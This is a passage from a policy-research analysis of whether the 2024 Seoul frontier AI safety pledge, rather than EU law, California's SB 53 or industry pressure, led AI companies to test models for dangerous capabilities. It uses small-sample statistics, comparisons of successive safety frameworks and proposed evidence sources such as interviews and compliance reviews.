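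The companies marked "yes" did very different amounts of work. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7, and it gave the model long virology tasks with specialised tools. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with experts with doctorates on questions about laboratory problems. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 relies mainly on question sets and does not give the model a risk level. None of the nine companies reported an uplift trial on the model the index covers.

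The same five companies also report tests meant to assess hacking risk. Four of them, all but xAI, report testing whether a model can automate AI research. The same four describe giving outside experts access before release.

### An exact test on nine companies

Five of the seven Seoul signatories report chemical or biological tests, and neither of the two non-signatories does. There are 126 ways to choose five of the nine companies, and 21 of them include only signatories. If signing had nothing to do with reporting, the chance of this split would therefore be one in six (Fisher's exact test). Few statisticians would call that good evidence of a link.

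Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge probably didn't cause them to start testing. Among the other six companies, two of the four signatories report tests, and neither of the two non-signatories does. If two of these six companies were picked at random, the chance that both would be signatories is 0.4 (six of 15 possible pairs). Meta had also tested a model before the summit. If it is left out too, xAI is the only one of the remaining five companies to report tests, and the chance that a company picked at random from those five would be a signatory is 0.6.

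With so few companies, a weak result was almost guaranteed. Researchers conventionally look for a result that would occur by luck alone less than 1 time in 20. With seven signatories and two other companies, only a perfect split, in which all seven signatories reported tests and neither of the others did, would meet that standard, with a chance of 1 in 36. In the group of six companies, even a perfect split would have a chance of 1 in 15. The test therefore cannot rule out a large effect of the pledge.

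The result also depends on what counts as a test. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of finding weaknesses in real software. The Future of Life Institute does not treat this as risk assessment, but counting it as a capability test would raise the signatories' total to six of seven and lower the chance to 1 in 12. Adding the hacking score that Mistral published in October 2026 would raise the total to all seven and produce the perfect split, but comparing Mistral's October model with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models from June or earlier would be unfair.

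Other evidence points the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues cite a press report that DeepSeek has tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without disclosing the results. If DeepSeek counts as a testing company and the table's other eight classifications stay the same, the gap between signatories and non-signatories shrinks from 71 points to 21. A gap at least that large would arise by chance 58% of the time. A few reasonable decisions about what to count can therefore move the probability of a chance result from 1 in 36 (about 3%) to 58%.

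A rough difference-in-differences estimate is possible if one assumes that the three companies with early frameworks were already testing in May 2024. With Meta, that makes four of the seven signatories before the summit and five in 2026. If neither non-signatory reported tests at either time, the estimate is

(5/7 − 4/7) − (0/2 − 0/2) = 1/7

or about 14 percentage points. The whole of it comes from xAI, whose earliest dated report of such tests appeared 18 days after the EU's duties began. The estimate also treats testing as a yes-or-no matter. Four signatories had no room to improve on that measure, even if the pledge led them to test more often or more thoroughly.

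### Country fits the pattern better than the pledge

The same calculation works for the other columns of the table. The last column of the table below gives the chance of a split at least as favourable to each explanation if that explanation were unrelated to which companies report tests.

| Possible explanation | Companies it applies to that report tests | Other companies that report tests | Chance |
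|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul pledge | 5 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 1 in 6 |
| Signed the EU code's safety chapter | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 in 6 |
| Belongs to the Frontier Model Forum | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Has a US institute agreement | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Has its headquarters in the United States | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 1 in 126 |

These figures do not show which cause was strongest. The Forum requires its members to do safety work, so companies may have been able to join because they tested. xAI's agreement with the US institute cannot explain the tests of Grok 4.1, because xAI's report on that model dates from November 2025 and the agreement dates from May 2026.

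One trial provides more direct evidence of the Forum's influence. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum coordinated and helped pay for a randomised trial of whether AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. The Forum's support clearly helped bring about the trial, although the largest developers fund the Forum and might have paid for the trial themselves.

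All five American companies in the table report tests, but all five also signed at Seoul, so we can't compare signers with non-signers among them. None of the other four companies reports tests. Mistral, which is French, and Z.ai, which is Chinese, signed the pledge, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are also Chinese, did not. The table therefore contains no sign that the pledge made a difference among companies from the same country.

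American companies face several pressures to test that companies elsewhere mostly do not. Four of the five had made promises to the White House in 2023. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, whenever they release a new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI released the models in the index after that date, so they may have had to publish something about their tests regardless of what they had promised at Seoul. The law was not yet in force when xAI published its report in November 2025, though xAI may have been preparing for it.

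In China, Zhang and colleagues explain, providers of public AI services must register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment standard covers 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights. A February 2024 draft had mentioned malware, self-replication and biological or chemical weapons. But according to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed such frontier risks as of mid-2026. A Chinese developer can therefore do extensive compliance work without running a capability test.

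Western companies that never signed would make a better comparison, because they face similar laws and customers. But the index selects companies largely by their models' position on a public leaderboard, and every Western developer it selected had signed at Seoul.

Some Western companies outside the index, including Apple and Stability AI, did not sign the pledge. They scored poorly in the study of the White House commitments, but so did the smaller signatories, and none of these companies competes with the leading developers on general-purpose models. At least one Western company, Magic, apparently published its framework before it joined the pledge. Nearly all the companies the pledge was aimed at signed it, which makes its effect hard to measure.

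### The promise that DeepSeek and Alibaba did make

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba signed at Seoul, but both made a similar promise seven months later, in December 2024. They were among seventeen Chinese companies that signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which a state-backed industry alliance organised. The companies agreed, in Zhang and colleagues' translation, to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public" and to keep testing throughout a model's life, including by red-teaming.

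Singer (2025) concludes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Seoul pledge probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The two texts cover many of the same subjects, sometimes in identical language. The organisers of the Seoul pledge had also approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the idea was known in China. He says China often launches its own version of an international initiative, sometimes before joining the original. In 2023, for example, it announced its own plan for governing AI two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

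If he is right, DeepSeek and Alibaba are poor examples of companies unaffected by the Seoul pledge. Any tests they ran because of the Chinese commitments would be an indirect effect of the pledge, which a comparison between signatories and non-signatories would miss. DeepSeek's unpublished tests could be an example. But the pledge and the Chinese commitments both resemble what leading developers were already doing, and the Chinese drafters could have learned about red-teaming without the pledge.

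The Chinese text leaves out the Seoul pledge's central idea, the threshold beyond which a company will not go. Singer suggests that the government wanted to signal support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that such thresholds might have looked too restrictive. Unlike the Seoul pledge, the Chinese commitments are linked to a regulator with power over all the signatories. The alliance takes guidance from China's industry ministry, and its earlier recommendations formed the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a Chinese company could reasonably treat the commitments as a sign of what the law will require.

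An update in July 2025 came closer to covering dangerous capabilities. It included a call for companies to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

Even so, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations, according to a 2025 survey cited by Zhang and colleagues. The survey was done by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Companies that answer mainly to a regulator may see little reason to publish, so the gap between Chinese and American companies could be smaller in testing than in publishing results.

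Z.ai, which had made both the Seoul and the Chinese promises, can be compared with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had made only the Chinese one. Singer counts sixteen of the seventeen companies that made the Chinese promise as new to such promises. The other must be Zhipu, as Z.ai was then called, because it was the only Chinese company to have signed at Seoul.

The second promise did little to improve Z.ai's public record. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it had run a final round of safety evaluations on the released version of its GLM-5 model, but gave no details. It had commissioned no outside tests before release. It reported a safety team of more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's restrictions. All three Chinese companies received an F for risk assessment.

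Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No corporate leader at the other eight companies has signed it. Despite Zhang's public concern and the company's signature on the Seoul pledge, Z.ai has not published any tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Meta, which refused the EU code and tests anyway

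Meta signed the Seoul pledge and refused to sign the EU's code, but still reports a broad set of tests on its model Muse Spark. Its case seems at first to show the pledge's effect separately from the EU's.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Muse Spark, without safeguards, met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model. For the hacking tests, Meta gave the model a full set of standard attack tools. Outside groups tested the model before Meta's staff used it widely. OpenAI, which unlike Meta signed the EU code, finished its outside tests of GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun.

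Meta's case shows that a developer can test seriously without signing the EU's code of practice. It is weaker evidence about the effect of EU law, because the AI Act still obliges Meta to test.

Meta was already testing before the Seoul pledge, but the pledge might still have affected how much its testing increased afterwards. Its biggest recent improvement came between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, when it rose from sixth place to fourth. The experts noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle. The new managers and California's law are both plausible causes of the improvement because they fit its timing, while a pledge made two years earlier, in May 2024, does not readily explain it.

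What companies test for could reveal more about the code's influence. The code requires every signatory to examine four risks, including large-scale manipulation of people. The Seoul pledge does not mention manipulation, so testing for it suggests the code had an influence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind report such tests, and xAI reports some simpler tests for deception and flattery. All three signed the code's safety chapter. Meta, which refused to sign, reports no manipulation tests.

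OpenAI and Mistral do not fit this pattern, because both signed the code but neither reports a manipulation test. There is little public evidence that the code changed what companies test for. It may have had more influence than this evidence suggests, because companies can send results to the AI Office without publishing them.

### Mistral, which signed both and published neither framework nor tests

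Mistral is evidence against the idea that signing commitments leads companies to test. It signed the Seoul pledge and the EU code, yet in June 2026 it had no framework, and the Future of Life Institute lists no capability tests for Mistral Large 3. The experts found its leadership the most dismissive of frontier risks of any company in the index.

A more charitable reading is that Mistral had no EU duty to test Mistral Large 3, which is probably true if the model is below the AI Act's computing threshold. If the model is above the threshold, Mistral may have tested it and sent the results to the AI Office. The Commission could not compel companies to hand over information before August 2026, so weak compliance until then would not be surprising.

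The same reading is harder to apply to the Seoul pledge, which required every signatory to publish a framework. Mistral missed the deadline, which passed sixteen months before the index closed. It could argue that its models were not at the frontier, but the pledge did not exempt companies with less advanced models from the deadline.

Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, had a diplomatic reason to sign the pledge whatever it thought about the risks, because France was to host the next summit. If several companies signed mainly to please a government, the signatories would include some that were less inclined to test than the average developer. Simply comparing signatories with non-signatories could then make the pledge look less effective than it was. The usual concern is the opposite bias, that companies sign because they already care about safety, which makes the pledge look too effective.

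The company did publish a hacking score in October 2026, two months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers and nearly two and a half years after Seoul. If outside pressure prompted the company to publish the score, that pressure more likely came from EU law than from the Seoul pledge. The company may also have just wanted to advertise the model.

### Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

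All twenty signatories promised a safety framework, so the promise alone cannot explain why only twelve published one. On METR's list, nine of the eleven American signatories have a framework (the exceptions are Inflection and IBM), compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. If country made no difference, an American lead at least that large would occur about 1 time in 25.

The three publishers from outside the United States are Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere had already made the White House commitments. Naver and G42 had not, and neither belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

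Naver and G42 also seem to have had limited exposure to EU law. The AI Act would require them to test for dangerous capabilities only if they offered a sufficiently advanced model in the EU. Neither is among the known signatories of the code. G42 published its framework almost six months before the duties began, and Naver published even earlier. A company with global ambitions might still want to be ready for European customers, so EU influence is possible, but much less likely than at Microsoft or Amazon. Of all the late adopters, these two have the fewest explanations for their decisions other than the Seoul pledge.

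South Korea co-hosted the summit, so Naver, a leading Korean developer, would have embarrassed its own government by ignoring the pledge. If officials pressed Naver to publish because it had signed, their pressure was part of how the pledge worked. But if they would have wanted a safety document from Naver without any summit, the pledge deserves less credit. Samsung, the other Korean signatory, published a document only about AI on its devices. Government pressure was therefore not enough to get a full framework from every Korean company, although Samsung may have had less need of one.

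Naver published a safety framework, but METR found no capability thresholds in it in *Common Elements*, and it is unclear whether the company has ever reported a capability test. The pledge may well have led Naver to publish the framework without leading it to run any tests.

For G42, the main rival explanation is access to computer chips. The company needs advanced American chips, whose export the US government controls, and a published safety framework could help to persuade Washington that G42 was a responsible buyer. G42 would have had that motive without the Seoul pledge. This explanation is plausible but unproven. A licence condition or a letter to American officials that mentioned the framework would support it. The timing fits the pledge better, because G42 published four days before the Paris summit opened and chip exports gave it no obvious reason to publish that week.

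G42's framework goes further than Naver's and includes capability thresholds. If the pledge prompted G42 to write it, the pledge produced a real plan for testing, though not necessarily any tests.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute in Abu Dhabi that also develops AI models, signed the same pledge on the same day as G42. It works under the same government, yet it had published no framework by December 2025. Neither the pledge nor the government's wishes can fully explain G42's framework, unless the government wanted different things from the two organisations.

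Something the two companies do not share must explain why they acted differently. G42 had help from METR and SaferAI, and it may have had more to gain from reassuring foreign partners and American officials. The pledge could still have been a cause, since the advisers were helping with a kind of document that G42 had promised at Seoul. It may have worked only on companies that also had a commercial reason to keep it.

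## What do companies' own documents say about why they acted?

Companies' own documents might show why they acted, because several companies gave a reason for publishing their frameworks and some recorded why they later changed them. Comparing G42 with the Technology Innovation Institute from outside can't show why only one of them published a framework.

Political scientists call this method process tracing. They search a single case for evidence that one possible cause would leave and the others would not. If the Seoul pledge made a company start testing, its files might contain a budget request justified by the pledge's Paris deadline. If EU law did, the request would more likely mention the AI Act, and the planned tests would follow the EU code's list of risks.

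### How much a trace can prove

Suppose it is an even bet whether the pledge was decisive for a company, meaning that the company would not have published a framework without it. We then learn that its framework cites Seoul. A company for which the pledge was decisive would very probably cite it, say with probability 0.9. But a company that would have published anyway also has good reason to mention a promise it is keeping, say with probability 0.6. With these invented numbers, the chance that the pledge was decisive becomes

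(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

The citation moves an even bet only to 60%.

An internal memo could be much stronger evidence, for example if a manager wrote that the company would have waited for EU law had it not promised a framework by February. Few managers are so frank, so the chance of such a memo might be only 20% even if the pledge was decisive, and 2% if it was not. Because the memo would be ten times more likely if the pledge was decisive, finding it would raise the probability that the pledge was decisive from 50% to 91%.

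| Evidence | Chance if the pledge was decisive | Chance if it was not | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework cites Seoul | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 27% |
| The framework does not cite Seoul | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% | 6% |
| A frank memo exists | 0.2 | 0.02 | 91% | 71% |
| A full search finds no memo | 0.8 | 0.98 | 45% | 17% |

On these numbers, a missing citation is more informative than a citation, because nearly every company that acted on the pledge would have cited it. A missing memo is weak evidence, since most companies would never have written one. If a company had most of the contents of its framework before Seoul, the initial estimate of the chance that the pledge caused it to act may be more fairly set at 20% than 50%. The pledge would then remain an unlikely cause even if the company cited it.

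All of this evidence is about publishing a framework. To conclude that the pledge caused testing, we would need evidence about the tests themselves.

### What the first frameworks cite

The first frameworks of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI differ in which outside influences they name.

| Company | How it refers to the Seoul pledge | Other outside influences it names |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The framework "has its genesis in" the pledge | Frontier Model Forum, for best practice |
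| Amazon | "Consistent with" Amazon's endorsement of the pledge | Frontier Model Forum, for descriptions of tests; METR, for feedback |
| Meta | "In line with" the pledge | None in its introduction |
| xAI | No mention | None |

None of the four introductions mentions EU law or the White House commitments. Microsoft makes the strongest claim for Seoul, because "genesis" is a statement about where the framework came from. Amazon and Meta say only that their frameworks fit the pledge, which would be just as true if they had planned to publish anyway. Meta (2025) used nearly the same phrase in its launch post. (The archived copy of Meta's framework has a February date but the version number 1.1, which the Future of Life Institute dates to July, so some of its wording may be from the later edition.)

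Even Microsoft's claim is about its written framework rather than its testing. In October 2023, before the pledge, Microsoft described its red-teaming and evaluation, along with a board it ran jointly with OpenAI to review frontier models before release. Meta's response to the Bletchley Park summit also had a section on model evaluations and red-teaming (Meta, 2023). The pledge could have led both companies to write a framework around work they were already doing.

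Meta's wording is better evidence of the Seoul pledge's influence than its citation of the pledge, because a company could add a citation to a finished document. Meta applies its framework to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, which is how the pledge defines frontier AI. It also aims to keep risks within "tolerable" levels, much as the pledge asks companies to say when a risk becomes intolerable. The AI Act uses other terms, such as "systemic risk", and a threshold for computing power. Meta seems to have worked from the Seoul text, so the pledge probably shaped its framework, although Meta might have written a different one without it.

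Amazon is the only one of the four that has publicly connected a test to the summits. In the July 2025 report on Nova Premier, Krishna and his co-authors link their conclusion about the model to commitments made at the Paris summit. They presumably mean the framework that Amazon published for Paris to fulfil its Seoul promise. This is more direct evidence than a citation in a framework, because the report describes tests that Amazon ran. But a company that would have run the tests anyway could also mention a public commitment, so this is still only modest evidence that the pledge caused the testing.

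xAI did not mention Seoul at all in its draft. On the invented numbers above, this would lower the chance that the pledge was decisive from 50% to 20%. Those numbers assume a company that explains itself, however, and xAI named no government, law or industry body anywhere in the draft. If it would have left out the pledge whatever its reasons, the omission reveals nothing, and the publication date on the opening day of the summit is the more useful trace.

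The same words from Naver or G42 would be stronger evidence for the pledge, because fewer rival explanations apply to them.

### What changed in later versions

Microsoft repeats the sentence about Seoul in its February 2026 version, but in the change log it describes the revision as an update following the completion of the EU code, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53.

One change affects which models Microsoft screens. In 2025, it screened models that it expected to have frontier capabilities or whose initial training used more than 10^26 operations. In 2026, it screens any model that falls under the frontier rules of laws such as the three it names. The EU's threshold is a tenth of Microsoft's old one, so the new rule could cover models that the company would previously have skipped. Microsoft also added a screening after post-training, the later stage of training in which developers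 refine a model's behaviour.

The effect on capability tests may be small, because the screening uses general benchmarks for skills such as reasoning and software engineering, and only models that do well enough on these are tested for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of risks, which aligns the list with the EU code. The company has no thresholds for either yet and is still researching how to test for them.

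Some of the changes loosened the framework. The 2025 version required Microsoft to repeat its in-depth capability tests at least every six months, while the 2026 version requires a repeat only when something material changes, such as a new option for customers to retrain the model. Microsoft attributes this change to emerging industry standards. It also now reviews the framework every twelve months instead of every six, to align with "regulatory obligations". A company could therefore cite the law as a reason to weaken commitments that went beyond legal requirements.

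Microsoft's change log is the closest public equivalent to the imagined memo. Microsoft has a motive to display its compliance, since regulators may read the document, but it probably would not have adopted the laws' definition of a frontier model if the laws had not influenced it.

xAI's framework changed more.

| Version | AI rules named in the introduction | Notable contents |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | None | Placeholders for thresholds, such as "X%" |
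| August 2025 | None | Two numerical limits for releasing a model |
| December 2025 | California's SB 53 | California's definition of catastrophic risk |
| June 2026 | The EU code | The EU code's four main risks |

xAI set two limits in the August 2025 version. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Neither limits dangerous capabilities. The biology and chemistry limit measures whether a model withholds help, so a model that knows how to make a weapon could pass by refusing to answer. xAI also listed several capability benchmarks in the same document but set no limits for them.

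In December, xAI stated that its framework complied with the Californian law. The framework had previously focused on events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. It now used the state's definition, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. The framework also cited the Frontier Model Forum's red-teaming practices although xAI was not a member, so the Forum had some influence beyond its membership.

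By June 2026, xAI's framework used the EU code's vocabulary throughout. In the new version, xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and lists uplift studies as a possible method. However, the sections on individual risks no longer name particular benchmarks or give numerical limits.

Similar wording alone would not show that the law influenced the companies, because legislation also draws on the companies' frameworks, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out. But Microsoft and xAI made these changes after the relevant rules were final, so the rules could not have copied them. Microsoft added references to the law and kept its reference to Seoul. xAI had no earlier reference to Seoul.

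Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly went further and wrote separate documents on legal compliance, dated December 2025 and May 2026. Separate documents could make motives easier to trace, because if a company makes a promise only in its voluntary framework, its lawyers may not have thought the law required it. But the separation could also mislead, because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the legal document.

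### Which promises does the law also demand?

Microsoft says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a voluntary reporting scheme, that the frameworks it deals with have "significant overlap in core expectations, such as risk assessment". Any of several frameworks could therefore have led it to assess risks, which makes the pledge's effect hard to isolate. One way round this is to look for a promise that only the pledge demands and see whether companies keep it, since the law cannot be their reason for doing so.

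| Promise at Seoul | EU code | California's SB 53 | Frameworks with a similar element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set risk thresholds | Required | Company describes its own | 9 of 12 |
| Assess models before release | Required | Company describes its approach | 9 of 12 |
| Do not deploy if the risk stays too high | Required | Only if the company's framework says so | 9 of 12 |
| Do not develop if the risk stays too high | Required | Only if the company's framework says so | 8 of 12 |

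The last column uses counts METR published in December 2025. METR's categories are close to the pledge's promises but not identical. For example, METR counts thresholds based on capabilities, while the pledge also allows other kinds.

The promise not to develop or deploy a model while its risk is unacceptable depended mainly on the Seoul pledge until the final EU code came out in July 2025. Companies that signed the code made the same commitment there, so for them the promise no longer rests on the pledge alone. It still depends mainly on the pledge for companies such as Meta that refused to sign the code.

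The pledge covers both development and deployment. METR counts nine frameworks that include a commitment to halt deployment and eight that include one to halt development, but only six contain both, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta and Microsoft. The last three are among the nine late adopters. Of the other six late adopters, Amazon, Naver and xAI promise only to halt deployment, Magic and Nvidia promise only to halt development, and Cohere promises neither. One could also count Magic and Nvidia as meeting both conditions, because a company that stops developing a model is unlikely to release it. Even then, four of the nine left out at least part of the strictest promise they had made at Seoul.

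Companies could meet the pledge's deadline with a document that omitted the most expensive commitment. The pledge therefore had limited effect on what the frameworks contained, even if it caused companies to publish them.

xAI's handling of this promise is the clearest trace in any of these documents, and it favours the law. In its February 2025 draft, the company made no promise to halt development. It also kept open the possibility of releasing a model that exceeded a threshold if the benefits seemed to outweigh the risks. In June 2026, it wrote that it would proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if the systemic risks were acceptable. These are the terms of EU law. xAI had agreed to a similar limit at Seoul 25 months earlier, but it put a promise to halt development into its framework only about a month before the Commission could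 start enforcing the AI Act's rules.

xAI still judges for itself whether a risk is acceptable, so adopting the code's language may not have changed what it does. But if the pledge had prompted the promise, xAI would have had little reason to wait so long or to write it in European legal terms.

### Why did four companies weaken their promises to pause?

As described above, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its policy, which METR dates to February 2026, 21 months after Seoul.

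Three of the four companies had frameworks before the summit, and when METR first compared company frameworks in August 2024, it found that they included conditions for halting development and deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had therefore promised to halt under certain conditions both in their own documents and at Seoul. If a promise made twice did not last, a government-backed pledge without penalties probably does little to hold companies to a commitment that has become difficult to keep.

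Defenders of the companies can argue that competition changed. A company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, which could leave the world no safer. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All of them want other well-resourced companies, including some in China, to stop at the same time under terms that outsiders can verify.

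This is a serious argument about safety policy, but it does not support the claim that the pledge worked. The Seoul text has no exception for what rivals do. If companies keep their promise only when competitive pressure is low enough, that pressure largely determines what they do.

Another reply is that the promise always applied only if a company could not bring a risk below a threshold it had chosen itself. The text in AGORA also allows signatories to change their approaches if they publicly explain why. From the start, Meta's framework required it to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own enabled nothing unique.

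This reply is partly right, so weakening a promise to pause does not automatically break the Seoul pledge. But if a company can choose the threshold, revise its approach and take account of its rivals, it has promised very little about any particular model.

Microsoft is an exception to the general retreat. Its 2026 framework keeps the company's 2025 promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The promise may be easier for Microsoft to keep if its models are further from the danger thresholds. Even so, Microsoft's decision to keep it shows that competition did not force every signatory to retreat.

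Anthropic, OpenAI and Google weakened their promises even though they had also signed the EU code, which has its own rule against proceeding at unacceptable risk. The retreat therefore does not simply show that the pledge was weak and the law strong. The Commission had no enforcement powers when the institute collected its evidence, so the code was not yet much more forceful than the pledge.

These companies received the four highest grades for risk assessment in the same index that criticised them over pauses, so their retreat doesn't mean they test less. The retreat is evidence that the pledge has little influence on how companies respond to a worrying test result, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the pledge led them to test in the first place.

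### What insiders have said about motives

Almost all the public explanations come from official company statements. No engineer or executive appears to have said publicly that a particular capability test happened because of the Seoul pledge, or that it would have happened anyway.

Amazon came closest to describing its motives when it signed. The company said the commitments "in many ways represent the culmination of a multi-year effort", according to AWSInsider (2024). Taken literally, this counts against the pledge having had a large effect, since the work began years before Seoul. But nine months later, Amazon presented its framework as consistent with the pledge. Both statements can be true if Amazon already had safety practices and the pledge led it to turn them into a framework.

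Each statement also suited its audience. A company that has just signed a pledge wants to look as if it was responsible all along, which leads it to understate the pledge's effect. A company publishing a document for a summit wants to please the governments that asked for it, which leads it to overstate the effect. Adjusting every statement in the same direction therefore can't correct for the bias.

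Private testimony could also be wrong, even if sincere, because no witness saw what the company would have done without the pledge. Someone who spent months negotiating the pledge for a company has a motive to believe that it mattered. An engineer who ran the tests may never have heard of it, even if it was the reason managers approved the budget.

The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice, and stated motives are even harder to check. The institute also surveys companies, and five of the nine responded for the 2026 index. The survey's 34 questions are grouped under headings such as whistleblowing, external testing and safety practices, but no heading covers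 the reasons for those practices.

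## What evidence could isolate the pledge's own effect?

Budget requests, emails and people's memories may show why each company decided to pay for capability tests, but most of this evidence is private. The table ranks four kinds of evidence, from best to worst, by how well they could separate the Seoul pledge's effect from the effects of EU law and industry pressure.

| Evidence | If the pledge caused the testing | If EU law did | If industry pressure did | How obtainable |
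|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records of late adopters | Managers approved tests between May 2024 and February 2025, citing the Paris deadline | Managers approved tests for August 2025, citing the AI Act | Managers cited a customer, an investor or the Frontier Model Forum | Very hard |
| Government papers on the negotiations | Companies resisted a promise, gave in, then started doing what it said | Companies accepted it because the AI Act would soon require the same | Companies supplied the wording from their existing practice | Hard |
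| Interviews with staff at late adopters | Nobody had planned tests before May 2024, and the promise got them approved | The legal team started the planning | A customer's question or a rival's report started it | Moderate |
| Independent compliance reviews | Tests began under the framework written for Paris | Tests began when the company compared its work with the EU code | Tests were older than the framework | Moderate, with some already promised |

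A researcher with limited time should probably start with interviews, because they need no court order or government consent, and use them to find out which records exist.

### Records from inside the companies

The most useful company records are those written before anyone asked about the pledge's effect. If a late adopter approved the budget for a biological uplift trial in April 2024, the month before the pledge, then the pledge did not cause that trial. A budget request from September 2024 that cited the Paris summit would be evidence that the pledge had an effect.

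A testing request that managers refused before Seoul and approved afterwards would be even better evidence, because it would show that the safety team's enthusiasm had not been enough. The managers would still need to have recorded why they approved it. The EU enacted the AI Act within weeks of the summit, and the company's models may have become more capable in the meantime, so either could also explain the approval.

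Legal advice could help rule out the AI Act. If a company's lawyers wrote in mid-2024 that it needed no tests before August 2025, but it began testing in autumn 2024 anyway, the law would be a poor explanation for the timing. But companies can usually keep legal advice confidential, even in court, so it is the least likely of the records to become public.

Web archives keep old job advertisements, and many employees list their start dates online. A researcher could check when each late adopter first advertised for people to test models for biological or cyber risks. A rise in these first advertisements between May 2024 and February 2025 would fit the pledge, while a rise in the following six months would fit the EU duties better. The evidence would be fairly weak, since companies can use contractors or move existing staff, and they rarely explain in an advertisement why they created the job.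 But it is easy to collect and doesn't require the companies' consent.

### What the host governments know

The British and South Korean governments negotiated the pledge with the companies, so their files probably contain successive drafts, the companies' comments and a list of everyone the governments invited. The terms that companies refused would be especially informative. If several companies struck out a clause that named biological or cyber tests, the pledge is unlikely to have caused them to run those tests later. If a company protested that it could not set thresholds by February 2025 and then did so, the pledge probably changed its plans.

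A company's agreement to the pledge without objection would be harder to interpret. The company might already have been testing its models, or it might have thought the promise to assess risks was too vague to matter.

The governments' list of invitations could also improve the comparison group. A developer that declined an invitation is a better match for a signatory than one that never received an invitation. There may be few Western developers that declined.

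Anyone can request the British papers under the Freedom of Information Act, and South Korea has a similar law. But British officials can withhold information that would harm international relations or a company's commercial interests, and they could plausibly cite both reasons here. They might be more willing to release only the drafts, with company names removed. Researchers could then see which promises were contested, but not who contested them.

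### Asking people at the late adopters

Interviews are most useful at companies that had published no framework before Seoul, because staff there can say what was planned before May 2024. Nine of these companies later published one. At each, a researcher would interview an engineer, a budget holder and a lawyer, because they would have seen different parts of the decision. That would take 27 interviews.

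Interviewers should ask about the Seoul pledge last, because opening with whether it made a difference invites a polite yes. They should first ask for a dated history of the company's tests, then who proposed each one, who paid for it and what nearly stopped it. If nobody has mentioned Seoul by then, the pledge was probably not prominent in the decision to test. Interviewers should also ask everyone the same questions and request a document for each important date, because later events will have changed how people remember 2024.

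Former employees may speak more freely than current ones, but some will have signed confidentiality agreements. The people who agree to take part may also be those who care most about voluntary commitments, so the researcher should report how many people refused at each company.

### Independent reviews of compliance

In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning such reviews, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). G42's review could be particularly valuable, because G42 had fewer reasons besides the Seoul pledge to test for dangerous capabilities than most other late adopters did.

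A reviewer could have access to much of the evidence a researcher would want. Homewood and colleagues list possible sources that include organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews and the company's code. But the minimal review they describe relies on sources such as published documents and organisation charts, which would rarely show when a company first planned a test. Their more ambitious version adds internal reports and interviews.

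The bigger limitation is that these reviews assess whether a company keeps its promises, and a company could fully comply with a framework it would have written without the pledge. Reviewers could fix much of this by recording when the company first planned each test and which document authorised it. That would add little work to a review that already covers internal reports.

Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Employees may also censor themselves in front of a reviewer, although some in other industries have told auditors about problems they had kept from senior management.

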